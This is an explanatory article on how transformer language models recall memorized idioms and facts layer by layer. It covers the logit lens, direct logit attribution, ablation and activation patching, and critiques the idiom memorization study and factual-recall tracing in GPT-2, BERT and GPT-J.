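# How transformers recall memorized words and facts, layer by layer

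## How can a model's prediction be read before its last layer?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current ones are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. Small models have a dozen layers, and some large ones have around a hundred. Each layer adjusts the vectors that represent the text, and the network turns a vector into a prediction only after the last layer. Many predictions follow from grammar and context, but others depend on a particular string or fact in the training text, such as "milk" after "crying over spilt" or "Apple" after "Beats Music is owned by".

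Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, want to know at which layers a memorized word emerges and which parts of the network supply it. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) reported in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* that a memorized word first rises to the top of the model's ranking of possible next words and only later gains most of its probability. Supporting such a claim requires a way to extract a prediction before the model finishes its computation, and some check that this prediction is relevant to the output.

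### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of this research uses GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Some words take several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When an answer spans several tokens, studies of recall usually follow only the first, so "Wash" stands in for "Washington".

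An embedding matrix supplies a starting vector for each token, 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2. From then on the network keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. With h_l for the hidden state at one position after layer l, the update is

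h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l is the output of the layer's attention and m_l the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network). Applying the rule from the bottom of a stack of L layers to the top gives

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Each component can only add to this sum, so it can remove what an earlier one added only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

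Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over only that position and earlier ones, multiplies the vectors there by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream. After "crying over spilt", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "spilt", the last input position, called the prediction position. Information about "crying" can reach that vector only through attention.

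The MLP works on each position separately. In its classic form it multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, rewrite that computation as a sum:

m_l = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_n v_n, with c_i = f(k_i · x)

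Here x is the MLP's input, f is the nonlinear function, and the dot marks a dot product, a number that measures how well two vectors line up. Each vector k_i detects a pattern. The activation c_i is its response to the current input, and the MLP adds the value vector v_i to the stream, scaled by c_i. The value vectors are fixed after training, so only the activations change from one input to the next. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 value vectors in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in all. An experimenter can switch off any single term by setting its activation to zero and leaving the rest of the network as it was.

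Newer models use modified MLPs. Llama 3 uses gated MLPs, in which each activation is the product of two responses to the input. DeepSeek-V3 divides its MLPs into many "experts" and runs only some of them on each token. Both designs still add a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream.

Three steps turn the last layer's output vector into token probabilities. First, a final normalization brings the vector to a standard size. In GPT-2, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Models such as Llama 2 skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Next, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token w in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the normalized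 vector with u_w, the token's vector in the unembedding matrix W_U. Finally, the softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities that add up to 1.

The softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, while adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by e, about 2.7. Geva and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show that adding one term of the MLP sum, c_i v_i, to the stream multiplies the unnormalized probability of token w by exp(c_i (u_w · v_i)). Because u_w · v_i is fixed after training, each value vector defines a ranking of the vocabulary that doesn't depend on the input. One value vector in GPT-2 gives its highest scores to "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

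Some value vectors are harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for common themes among the 30 highest-scoring tokens of sampled vectors. In GPT-2, 37 percent of those tokens fitted a theme, against 16 percent for random vectors with matching statistics. The annotators found the task hard and may have missed some themes. The complete output of an MLP was even harder to interpret, with only 11.8 percent of its top tokens fitting a theme when function words and punctuation were excluded. This is a good reason to study the separate terms rather than their total.

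### Reciting a phrase and recalling a fact

Researchers define "memorized" in several ways. Some apply it to training examples whose presence in the training data measurably changes a model's behavior on them, so whether an example counts as memorized depends on the model and even on the training run. Haviv and colleagues instead set conditions on the text. The prompt must have only one correct continuation, whatever the surrounding context, and that continuation must depend on the whole prompt, so that removing or changing part of it would allow other continuations.

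"Crying over spilt" qualifies because someone who had never met the phrase might continue with "wine", "water" or "juice", and "over spilt" alone has little connection with "milk". "It's raining cats and" does not qualify, because "cats" alone suggests "dogs". If a model completes a qualifying prompt correctly, it has very probably recalled the phrase rather than worked out the word. If it answers wrongly, it may still have stored some trace of the phrase and failed to retrieve it.

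A correct factual completion is weaker evidence of memory than a correctly completed idiom. Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Kuwait, continent, Asia). Many wordings can express the same triplet, and one wording often permits several reasonable next words. The prompt may also contain clues to the answer. A model can predict a Spanish-speaking country after "Federico López was born in" without having memorized anything about the man.

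The cue in an idiom is the exact string, whereas in a factual prompt one group of tokens names an entity about which the model may have stored many facts, and the remaining tokens determine which fact is wanted. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates the subject's tokens from the rest and focuses on the last-subject position, where the entity's final token sits. In "Beats Music is owned by", this is the end of "Music". It is the first position that can draw on the whole name, and information gathered there must reach "by" before it can affect the prediction.

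### The logit lens

Every hidden state in the stack has the same length as the last one. The final normalization, the unembedding and the softmax will therefore accept any of them, and applying them to the state after layer l gives a full probability distribution over the vocabulary:

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(h_l))

This is the logit lens, and p_l is the layer distribution. At l = L, p_l is the model's actual output. At earlier layers, it is exactly what the model would output at this position if all the later layers added nothing.

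The formula includes the normalization because, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains, training fitted the unembedding to normalized vectors. The normalization affects probabilities more than ranks, since dividing all the logits by one positive number keeps their order but makes the distribution flatter or more peaked. Haviv and colleagues leave it out of their projection, following the 2022 paper on value vectors, which reports that its own findings also hold with it.

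An invented example shows how ranks and probabilities come apart. Suppose the vocabulary has just four tokens and the prompt is "crying over spilt". The lens gives these readings at three depths:

| Token | Early: logit | Early: probability | Middle: logit | Middle: probability | Late: logit | Late: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 0 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.35 | 6 | 0.97 |
| wine | 1 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
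| water | 1 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| the | 2 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.01 |

"Milk" moves from last place to first between the early and middle readings, but its probability is still only 0.35. It stays first in the late reading, where its probability nearly triples. A researcher who recorded only the top token would see no change between the middle and late readings, even though most of the increase in probability happens there.

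The gap between rank and probability is far wider with a real vocabulary. If one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens had a logit of 2 and all the others had 1.5, it would rank first with a probability of about 0.00003. To reach a probability of 0.97, its logit would have to be about 14 higher than the others. A token can therefore rank first for many layers while its probability stays close to zero.

The sum for h_L partly explains why a matrix trained on the network's final state can also decode a state from the middle. An intermediate state is a partial total, and the final state is that total plus whatever the remaining layers add. If those additions are small, or mostly strengthen a direction already present, the partial total will resemble the final one. Addition alone does not guarantee this, because a network could keep its information in an unrelated code until the last layer and translate it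 there. A lens would then produce nonsense at every earlier layer.

In *interpreting GPT*, the blog post that introduced the logit lens, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) found that GPT-2 does not work this way. The post takes the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and shows the top token after every second layer for a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes yield nonsense. Later layers yield words of the right grammatical type, and then better candidates. After "an aut", the lens shows "oreceptor" at an intermediate stage and the correct "oregressive" later. After "model with 175", it shows "million" for some layers, but the model finally predicts a comma instead of the correct "billion".

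The ranks gave a stronger result than the top tokens did. By the middle layers, the model's final token was usually already among the leading candidates, even when another token ranked first. The difference between the readings' distributions and the final output, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then shrank smoothly.

The input disappeared faster than nostalgebraist expected. After a single layer, the state already looked more like the eventual output than like the input token. An addendum qualifies this, because the divergence is not a true distance and the jump looks far smaller when measured from the input's side. Input tokens also often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

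A prediction can also emerge abruptly. The post tests a text that repeats the words "when people say plasma" and stops just before the second "plasma". GPT-2 predicts the word correctly, but "plasma" stays far down the ranking until the very last layers. The information needed to copy the word must have been in the network all along, in a form that the lens did not pick up.

The post suggests two reasons for the gradual cases. Each layer adds to its input, so it can leave the state unchanged by adding nothing, and there is little reason for the encoding to change from layer to layer. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favors many small changes over one big one. The argument is plausible but informal, and the observations come from a handful of passages. A note added in 2021 describes trials on other models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. A modified decoder helped a great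 deal with some of them, so the plain lens does not suit all models equally. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cautions that the lens's readings can be poorly calibrated in early layers, and researchers have built versions with learned corrections. The plain lens is still widely used, and *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) extended it to the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models.

### One component's share of a logit

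The lens shows the running total. Often the more useful quantity is what a single component added to it, and the same projection supplies that too. Since the last hidden state is a sum, and a dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, the logit of token w splits up:

logit(w) = u_w · h_0 + Σ (u_w · a_l) + Σ (u_w · m_l)

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit, and splitting the logit this way is called direct logit attribution. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the two methods, the logit lens projects the accumulated state, while direct logit attribution projects only the change that a single layer made. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of factual recall, uses a finer split. It separates attention into heads and MLPs into individual neurons, then divides a head's contribution by the earlier tokens it came from.

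Normalization slightly complicates the formula. Elhage and colleagues explain that its learned scales and its subtraction of the average are fixed operations that can be merged into W_U, but the division by the vector's size depends on the whole sum. Researchers usually take that size from the actual run and hold it constant. The contributions then add up correctly for that run, but they can't be used to predict what would happen if a component were missing.

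Suppose two components raise the score of "milk" from 2 to 6 in the invented example. An MLP term whose value vector scores 2 for "milk" has an activation of 1.5, so it contributes 3, and an attention head contributes the other 1. The MLP term multiplies the odds of "milk" against each rival by about 20, and the head multiplies them by about 2.7. A value vector for drinks in general would not have had this effect, because it would have raised "wine" and "water" along with "milk" and separated the three only from "the".

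These figures cover only the direct route from a component to the output. A component can also act through later ones, either by feeding its output into a head or MLP or by influencing where a head attends. If it influences attention, its output need not favor the right token at all. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) strongly objects to ignoring these indirect routes. It argues that when an MLP acts through a later head, the correct calculation passes the MLP's output through that head's matrix before the unembedding. A projection that skips this step describes a side effect, and the resulting interpretation can look sensible but be an illusion. The objection applies most to components in early layers, which have many others after them, and hardly at all to the last MLP, whose output has no other route.

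### Testing what the network uses

Similarly, a token that appears in the lens's distribution for a layer is recoverable from the hidden state, but later layers may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes the logit lens as correlational for this reason. The lens can also miss information that later layers depend on, if that information never shows up as a high-ranking token, as the "plasma" case suggests. To find out what the network uses, an experimenter has to change something inside it and watch the output.

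The bluntest such change is ablation, which removes a component's output, most simply by setting it to zero. Geva, Bastings and colleagues zero whole attention or MLP outputs at the last-subject position, ten consecutive layers at a time. In each layer of a chosen range, Haviv and colleagues zero either the ten terms of the MLP sum that contribute most or all the others, and count how often the model's top token changes.

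Ablation can detect when later components depend on an earlier one, which a projection cannot. In the milk example, removing the late MLP term leaves "milk" with a final logit of 3 and a probability of 0.60, lower than before but still in first place. Removing the early component that raised "milk" from 0 to 2 should, by addition alone, leave it at 4, with a probability of 0.80. But if the late MLP term and the head contribute only when "milk" already leads, they now contribute nothing, and "milk" stays at 0 and finishes last, with a probability of 0.07. The early component's direct contribution is 2 in either case, so measuring how much of the later computation depends on it requires running the network again without it.

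Ablation also has weaknesses. A component may almost never output zero, so setting its output to zero can damage the prediction partly by putting the network in an unusual state. Some experimenters substitute the component's average output to reduce this effect. An unchanged prediction is also ambiguous, because another part of the network may hold the same information or compensate for the loss.

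Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a different run, which keeps the inserted values realistic. The standard design uses three runs and two prompts that differ in one respect. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate it with a source prompt about the Eiffel Tower and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". The first two runs record the hidden states for each prompt. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one hidden state with its counterpart from the same layer of the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that state was enough to cause the change in this context. Researchers measure the effect by comparing a score, such as the difference between the two answers' logits, with and without the swap.

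In the demonstration, the swapped state came from layer 20 at the token "Tower". The logit lens ranked "France" first there and "Paris" third, yet the model output "Paris" after the swap. The top-ranked token was therefore a poor guide to how the rest of the network would use the state. A single successful swap does not show that the state was necessary, since other states might have worked too, and it covers only one pair of prompts. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure over many layers, positions and pairs.

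## What did the idiom experiments find, and does it hold for facts?

Studying how a model recalls memorized text requires prompts that the model can complete only from memory. Haviv and colleagues built theirs from English idioms, whose meanings don't follow from their words. "Play it by ear", for example, means to improvise. The researchers used the logit lens to read the layer distributions for these prompts, switched off parts of one model's MLPs, and then repeated the readings on statements of fact.

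### Prompts that call for memory

Each prompt needed a single correct ending that depended on the whole prompt, which ordinary text rarely has. For example, "To get there fast, you can take this" might continue with "route", "train", "plane" or "advice", and a model can produce any of them from a general knowledge of English.

Many idioms fail these conditions, so Haviv and colleagues filtered the candidates they had gathered from three existing collections and a language-school website. They dropped idioms of fewer than four words because short prompts leave too many options. For example, "break a" could end in "promise" or "heart" as well as "leg". They also gave four language models fragments of each prompt, one to four words long, and dropped the idiom if at least three of the models could produce the last word from a fragment. This test removed "go back to the drawing board". They then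 compared the last word with each word of the prompt using GloVe, a set of vectors in which words of similar meaning lie close together, and dropped idioms with a similarity score above 0.75, including "boys will be boys".

The filters removed 55.7 percent of the candidates, mostly because of their length. The remaining 814 idioms average 4.7 words and include "think outside the box" and "make a mountain out of a molehill". Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2023) released them as *IdioMem*, with scripts for collecting the idioms and running the experiments.

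The fragment test removes an idiom only if at least three of four models can complete it from a fragment. One of those models, GPT-2 medium, is also a subject of the study. If GPT-2 medium alone can complete an idiom from a fragment, the idiom stays in the dataset, and the model's success on it may partly depend on a clue in the fragment.

The study covers two sizes of GPT-2 and two of BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. For BERT, Haviv and colleagues replaced the last word with a mask and added a period after it.

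| Model | Layers | Parameters | Idioms completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 345 million | 364 (44.7%) |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 774 million | 392 (48.2%) |
| BERT base | 12 | 110 million | 230 (28.3%) |
| BERT large | 24 | 340 million | 305 (37.5%) |

The idioms that a model completes correctly form its memorized set, and the rest form its unmemorized set. A third set contains short Wikipedia excerpts with the same spread of lengths, on the assumption that a model has memorized little of such text. The unmemorized set may include a few idioms that the model has stored but failed to retrieve. Haviv and colleagues argue that these don't undermine the comparison as long as the memorized set involves more recall.

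In all three sets, the curves follow the token the model finally outputs, whether or not it is correct. For an unmemorized idiom, they therefore show a wrong word rising. The token always ends in first place because it was chosen for being the model's final output.

### What the lens showed

For each set and each layer, Haviv and colleagues averaged the token's rank and its probability. Both improve with depth in every set, but for memorized idioms they do so at different layers. In GPT-2 large, the average rank starts at around 3,000 and improves until layer 20 of 36, while the average probability stays below 0.1. The probability then climbs steeply through the remaining layers. Haviv and colleagues call these two stages, promotion and sharpening, "candidate promotion" and "confidence boosting". In all four models, the average probability for memorized idioms ends above 0.6, compared with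 about 0.2 for unmemorized idioms and Wikipedia text, where the two stages are weaker and often hard to tell apart.

Much of the difference in final probability is expected. A memorized idiom has one correct ending, which the model has found, while a Wikipedia excerpt may have many good continuations, and on an unmemorized idiom the model is guessing. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports a late burst of probability for both memorized and unmemorized text, so the late rise is not unique to memory.

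Memorized answers also start further down the ranking. The average starting rank in GPT-2 medium is about 6,000 for memorized idioms and 3,000 for the other sets, and in GPT-2 large it is about 3,000 and 1,500. Rarer final words in idioms probably don't explain the gap, because the token's rank after the first layer correlates only weakly with its frequency in Wikipedia (−0.22 and −0.18 in the GPT-2 models, −0.19 in BERT base and +0.15 in BERT large).

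Haviv and colleagues offer a different explanation. Early layers pick up local patterns, and the last word or two is often enough to predict an ordinary next word, whereas completing an idiom requires the whole prompt. This fits how they selected the idioms, but they did not test it directly. On a logarithmic scale, the gap in starting ranks also looks much smaller, especially in BERT, and the sets differ more clearly in the upper layers.

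### What the averages hide

A few badly ranked tokens can dominate an average rank. If 99 tokens rank first and one ranks 20,001st, the average is 201, though no token ranks near 201. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022), a paper on scoring predictions of missing database facts, describes this bias and favors the geometric mean as a compromise. The harmonic mean has the opposite bias, toward well-ranked cases. In an appendix, Haviv and colleagues plot the ordinary average on a logarithmic axis, which changes the plot's scale but doesn't remove the bias.

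In another appendix, Haviv and colleagues break the average down by sorting GPT-2 medium's memorized idioms into seven clusters, based on the token's rank and probability at every layer. In every cluster, the probability starts to rise quickly in the middle layers and finishes above 0.5. The ranks vary far more. The largest cluster, with about 55 percent of the idioms, already has a good rank at the start. According to the plot's labels, that cluster contains 191 idioms and the others contain 70, 39, 18, 13, 9 and 3. The total is 343, which is 21 fewer than the 364 idioms that the model completed.

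If those 191 idioms contributed almost nothing to the average starting rank of 6,000, the other 152 would have to start at about 13,500 on average. The large rise in rank in the published curve therefore comes mostly from a minority of the idioms. A typical memorized ending starts much closer to the top rank. The late gain in probability, however, appears in every cluster.

Averaging can also distort the shape of a curve. Psychologists met this problem when studying learning, and *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites an early warning by the psychologist Estes that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. If each person in a group learns a rule suddenly but at a different time, the group's average performance improves gradually. Similarly, each idiom's probability might jump within a single layer, but the average would still rise smoothly if that layer differed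 between idioms.

This objection casts less doubt on the order of the two stages than on their shape. When the average probability in GPT-2 large is below 0.1, fewer than a fifth of the idioms can have a probability of 0.5 or more, because probabilities can't be negative. Likewise, when the average rank is close to the top, few idioms can rank far below it. Most of the idioms must therefore have come near the top while their probability was still low. How near is uncertain, though, because an average rank of 30 looks almost the same as 1 on an axis that runs to 3,000.

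### Steady growth can look like two stages

Even if every idiom followed the average exactly, the curves would not establish that two different processes are at work. Rank and probability both depend on the logits, and a single steady change in the logits can move one long before the other. Suppose one token in GPT-2's vocabulary leads the 50,256 others by a logit margin m, and the others are all tied. Its probability is

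p = e^m / (e^m + 50,256)

| Margin m | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.00015 |
| 4 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.76 |
| 14 | 0.96 |

Suppose the margin starts below zero and every layer adds exactly 1 to it. The token takes first place as soon as the margin is positive. When the margin reaches 8, the probability is still below 0.06, but over the next four layers it rises to 0.76. A plot would show promotion, a long flat stretch and then sharpening, although every layer contributed the same amount to the margin.

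The delay comes from the size of the vocabulary, because the probability reaches one half only when the margin reaches about 10.8, the natural logarithm of the number of competing tokens.

This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of GPT-2. Real rivals are not tied, since a few score close to the leader and thousands score too low to matter much. With only 100 tied rivals, the halfway point would be a margin of 4.6, so the delay would be shorter but still present. There could still be two processes, but evidence for them has to come from something other than the gap between the two curves, such as a change in how fast the margin grows or in which components make it grow.

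In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) patched activations in GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and scored the results in several ways. The score based on rank jumps around layer 15, where the answer overtakes the last tokens ranked above it, and barely responds to anything else. The probability jumps around layer 17, although the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers grows only modestly there. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They therefore trust logit differences most, but the idiom study reports only ranks and probabilities.

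The idiom study's version of the lens omits the final normalization, so predictions could also sharpen in another way. If a hidden state grew longer without changing direction, the leading token would gain probability without any token changing rank. Late hidden states may well grow in this way. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured the size of MLP outputs in 11 models and found that it grows with depth and peaks in the final layers.

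### Can the readings identify a memorized idiom?

If the two stages are a distinctive sign of recall, a program given only the layer readings should be able to distinguish memorized idioms from unmemorized ones. Haviv and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers, which use a weighted sum of numbers to choose between two categories, and tested them on idioms held back from training. The table gives their accuracy in percent for each kind of input. Guessing would score 50 percent.

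| Input to the classifier | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at every layer | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 77.6 |
| Rank at every layer | 63.2 | 59.5 | 73.3 | 64.5 |
| Both | 83.6 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 76.9 |
| Final probability only | 79.5 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 74.2 |
| Final hidden state | 72.0 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 66.0 |

The probabilities separate the two sets well, but most of the accuracy comes from the last layer. Adding the earlier layers' probabilities improves accuracy by 5.1 points in GPT-2 medium and 6.5 in BERT base. In GPT-2 large the gain is 0.7 points, much smaller than the spread of more than 2 points between test splits.

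The ranks do much worse, and adding them to the probabilities slightly lowers the accuracy in all four models. Haviv and colleagues suspect that ranks carry little useful information, especially once the token has reached the top. This is a problem for the idea that promotion distinguishes recall from memory, because promotion is a change in rank. A possible reason, based on the clusters, is that more than half of the memorized idioms in GPT-2 medium start with a good rank, so a long climb cannot identify them.

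The labels also limit what we can conclude from the classifiers. "Memorized" here means the model got the last word right. Models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so a classifier that only detects confidence would score well whether or not the model had recalled anything.

### Removing parts of the MLPs

The lens readings do not show whether the early layers produce the answer. To test this, Haviv and colleagues reran GPT-2 medium on 100 randomly chosen memorized idioms, switching off parts of the MLPs in one, two or three consecutive layers at a time. In each of those layers, they removed either the ten largest of the MLP's 4,096 terms or the other 4,086. They measured a term's size as the strength of its activation times the length of its value vector.

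Removing the 4,086 smaller terms had these effects:

| Layers affected | How often the top token changes | Average rank of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every idiom | Worse than 6,000th |
| 2–10 | Less and less often with depth | More than 20 places lower, and 60 lower for layers 2–4 |
| 11–24 | Rarely | Stays at the top |

Removing just the ten largest terms in the first layer also destroyed recall. Doing the same in other layers affected the answer much less.

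The probabilities followed a different pattern from the ranks. Ablations in layers 1 to 9 cut the right token's average probability by up to 50 percent, unsurprisingly, since they often changed the answer. Switching off terms in just three middle or upper layers still cut it by up to 33 percent, though the token usually stayed in first place. Haviv and colleagues conclude that the promotion stage is crucial to recall even though it adds little probability, while the upper layers mainly affect confidence.

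These results show that the model needs its early MLPs to complete the idioms, which the lens alone could not establish. They don't show that it needs them specifically for memory, because Haviv and colleagues report no matching ablations on unmemorized idioms or Wikipedia text. Other experiments partly fill this gap. Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers one at a time in several models, including GPT-2 medium, and tested them on ordinary text. Deleting the first layer ruined the models' predictions, but deleting a middle layer did little damage. They infer that the first layer acts more like an extension of the embedding than like a normal layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely worsened the model's predictions.

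The first layer is critical for all predictions, so the collapse after damage to it is not evidence about memorized phrases, although Haviv and colleagues took it as a sign that the layer is especially critical for them. If ordinary predictions easily survive damage to layers 2 to 10 and idioms do not, recall may depend on those layers more than ordinary prediction does. The experiments are too different to settle this, since one set removes most of the MLP output from up to three layers and counts changed answers, while the others remove one whole layer and mostly measure average performance over long stretches of text.

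"Early" also refers to different depths in the two parts of the idiom study. In the ablations, damage falls sharply until around layer 10 of 24, or 42 percent of the way up. In GPT-2 large, the average rank keeps improving until layer 20 of 36, or 56 percent. The models differ, so the two depths need not match. But if promotion does continue past the depth where ablations stop mattering, then either attention supplies the later part of it or several MLPs contribute and no three of them are essential.

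The ablations only partly address the worry that steady growth can be mistaken for two stages. Ablating an early layer removes that layer's contribution and also corrupts the input to every layer above it, while ablating a layer near the top affects few others. Early ablations should therefore do more harm in most deep networks, including one in which every layer added the same amount to the right token's margin.

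A large lead over the second-ranked token also protects the top token when late layers are damaged. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) measured the gap between the two highest final logits in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. The gap averaged 7.68 on passages that the model reproduces word for word from its training data and 2.02 on other passages. If GPT-2 medium has a similar lead on memorized idioms, removing a late MLP could reduce that lead by several units without changing the top token, so a test that checks only the top token could miss the MLP's contribution.

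In the example with tied rivals, lowering the margin from 12 to 10.5 cuts the token's probability from 0.76 to 0.42, but the token stays far ahead of every rival, so its rank doesn't change. The 33 percent loss of probability in the upper layers could therefore mean that those layers add to the same lead that the lower layers began to build. A better test would measure each ablation's effect in logits and compare memorized idioms with ordinary predictions that have equally large leads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave a comparison matched for predictability to future work.

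### The same readings for facts

Facts are a less controlled test of recall than idioms. To limit guessing, Haviv and colleagues used LAMA-UHN, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements that excludes easily guessed ones. They kept only statements with the blank at the end and a single listed answer, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French". This left 17,855 statements covering 22 kinds of relation. GPT-2 medium, the only model they tested on facts, completed 786 of them correctly.

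At a success rate of 4.4 percent, some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. A model that answered "French" to every question about a native language would get some right without knowing anything about the people. The memorized facts may therefore include more guesses than the memorized idioms.

The curves nevertheless resemble those for idioms. The right token nears the top of the ranking by about layer 16 of 24, and its probability then rises rapidly. For incorrectly completed facts and Wikipedia text, rank and probability improve gradually, with no clear break between stages. Layer 16 is two-thirds of the way through the network, so "early" poorly describes where promotion ends for facts. The readings also cover only the prediction position, so they can't trace information that the model first gathers at the subject's tokens. Haviv and colleagues report no ablations for facts,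 so the curves are the only evidence, and steady growth in the margin could produce a similar pattern here too.

The main difference from idioms is that the average probability of a memorized fact falls from 0.62 to 0.21 over the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues attribute this to prompts that allow several good continuations, only one of which the dataset counts as correct. They checked 100 prompts by hand, and in 82 of them the model's top five tokens included more than one correct continuation.

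That check makes a low final probability unsurprising, but it does not explain why the drop comes so late. The alternative continuations were just as acceptable two layers earlier, when the right token still had an average probability of 0.62. Haviv and colleagues do not report a count of the alternatives at that depth, so it is unclear whether the alternatives became more probable only in the last two layers or whether those layers lowered the model's confidence for some other reason. Whatever the cause, the rise in a recalled fact's probability is largely temporary. By the final layer, its average probability is about the same as that of the next word in a Wikipedia excerpt.

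## Which parts of the network bring the right token to the top?

The readings for facts in the idiom study cover only the last position of each prompt. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject ends a few tokens earlier, so the network could retrieve facts about the company at "Music" well before "Apple" shows up in the readings at "by". Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced this route in the 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and arrived at three steps:

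1. MLPs in the early layers enrich the vector at "Music" with information about Beats Music.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, ownership, to "by".
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music" and add it to the vector at "by".

### Enriching the subject

In the upper layers, the logit lens at the last-subject position mostly shows words associated with the subject, although in principle it should show guesses at the next word. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor".

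Geva, Bastings and colleagues measured this with the attributes rate. For each subject, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about it, dropped common words and word fragments, and treated the remaining tokens as likely attributes. A hidden state's attributes rate is the percentage of the lens's top 50 tokens that belong to this set.

At the last-subject position, the rate climbs through the layers to nearly 50 percent. It stays much lower at the first subject token, the token just after the subject, and the prediction position. The input embeddings explain little of the rise, since averaging a subject's token embeddings gives a rate of only 4.1 percent in GPT-2 and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. The obvious weakness of this measure is that it counts any uncommon word from the paragraphs, whether or not the word states a fact about the subject.

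To find the source of these words, the researchers cancelled the MLP or attention outputs of ten layers at the subject's last token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. The rate fell by about 88 percent on average when they cancelled the early MLP outputs, and by less than 30 percent when they cancelled the attention outputs. Part of the MLP effect may be general damage, because GPT-2 needs its first layer for nearly every prediction, factual or not.

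Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealized way an MLP could store a fact. In "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head first copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP's first matrix then detects the two names together, and its second matrix adds directions that stand for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In the notation of the MLP sum, a vector k_i matches the full name and the value vector v_i holds the associated attributes. Real networks usually spread one such feature over many neurons.

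There is good evidence that value vectors promote recognizable groups of words, although most of these groups are broader than a single fact. The annotators who found themes in 37 percent of the top tokens in GPT-2 also examined WikiLM, a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text. There they found themes in 55.1 percent, against 22.7 percent for random vectors. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues also asked whether a token reaches first place because MLP terms raise it or because they push its rivals down. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they examined the ten largest terms in two kinds of MLP update and averaged the scores that these terms gave to one token:

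| Effect of the update | Token scored | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the model's final answer into first place for good | The final answer | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Drops the leading token from first place | The displaced token | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

A few terms strongly push the winning token up. The displaced token gets almost no net push, so it seems to lose its place mainly because other tokens overtake it.

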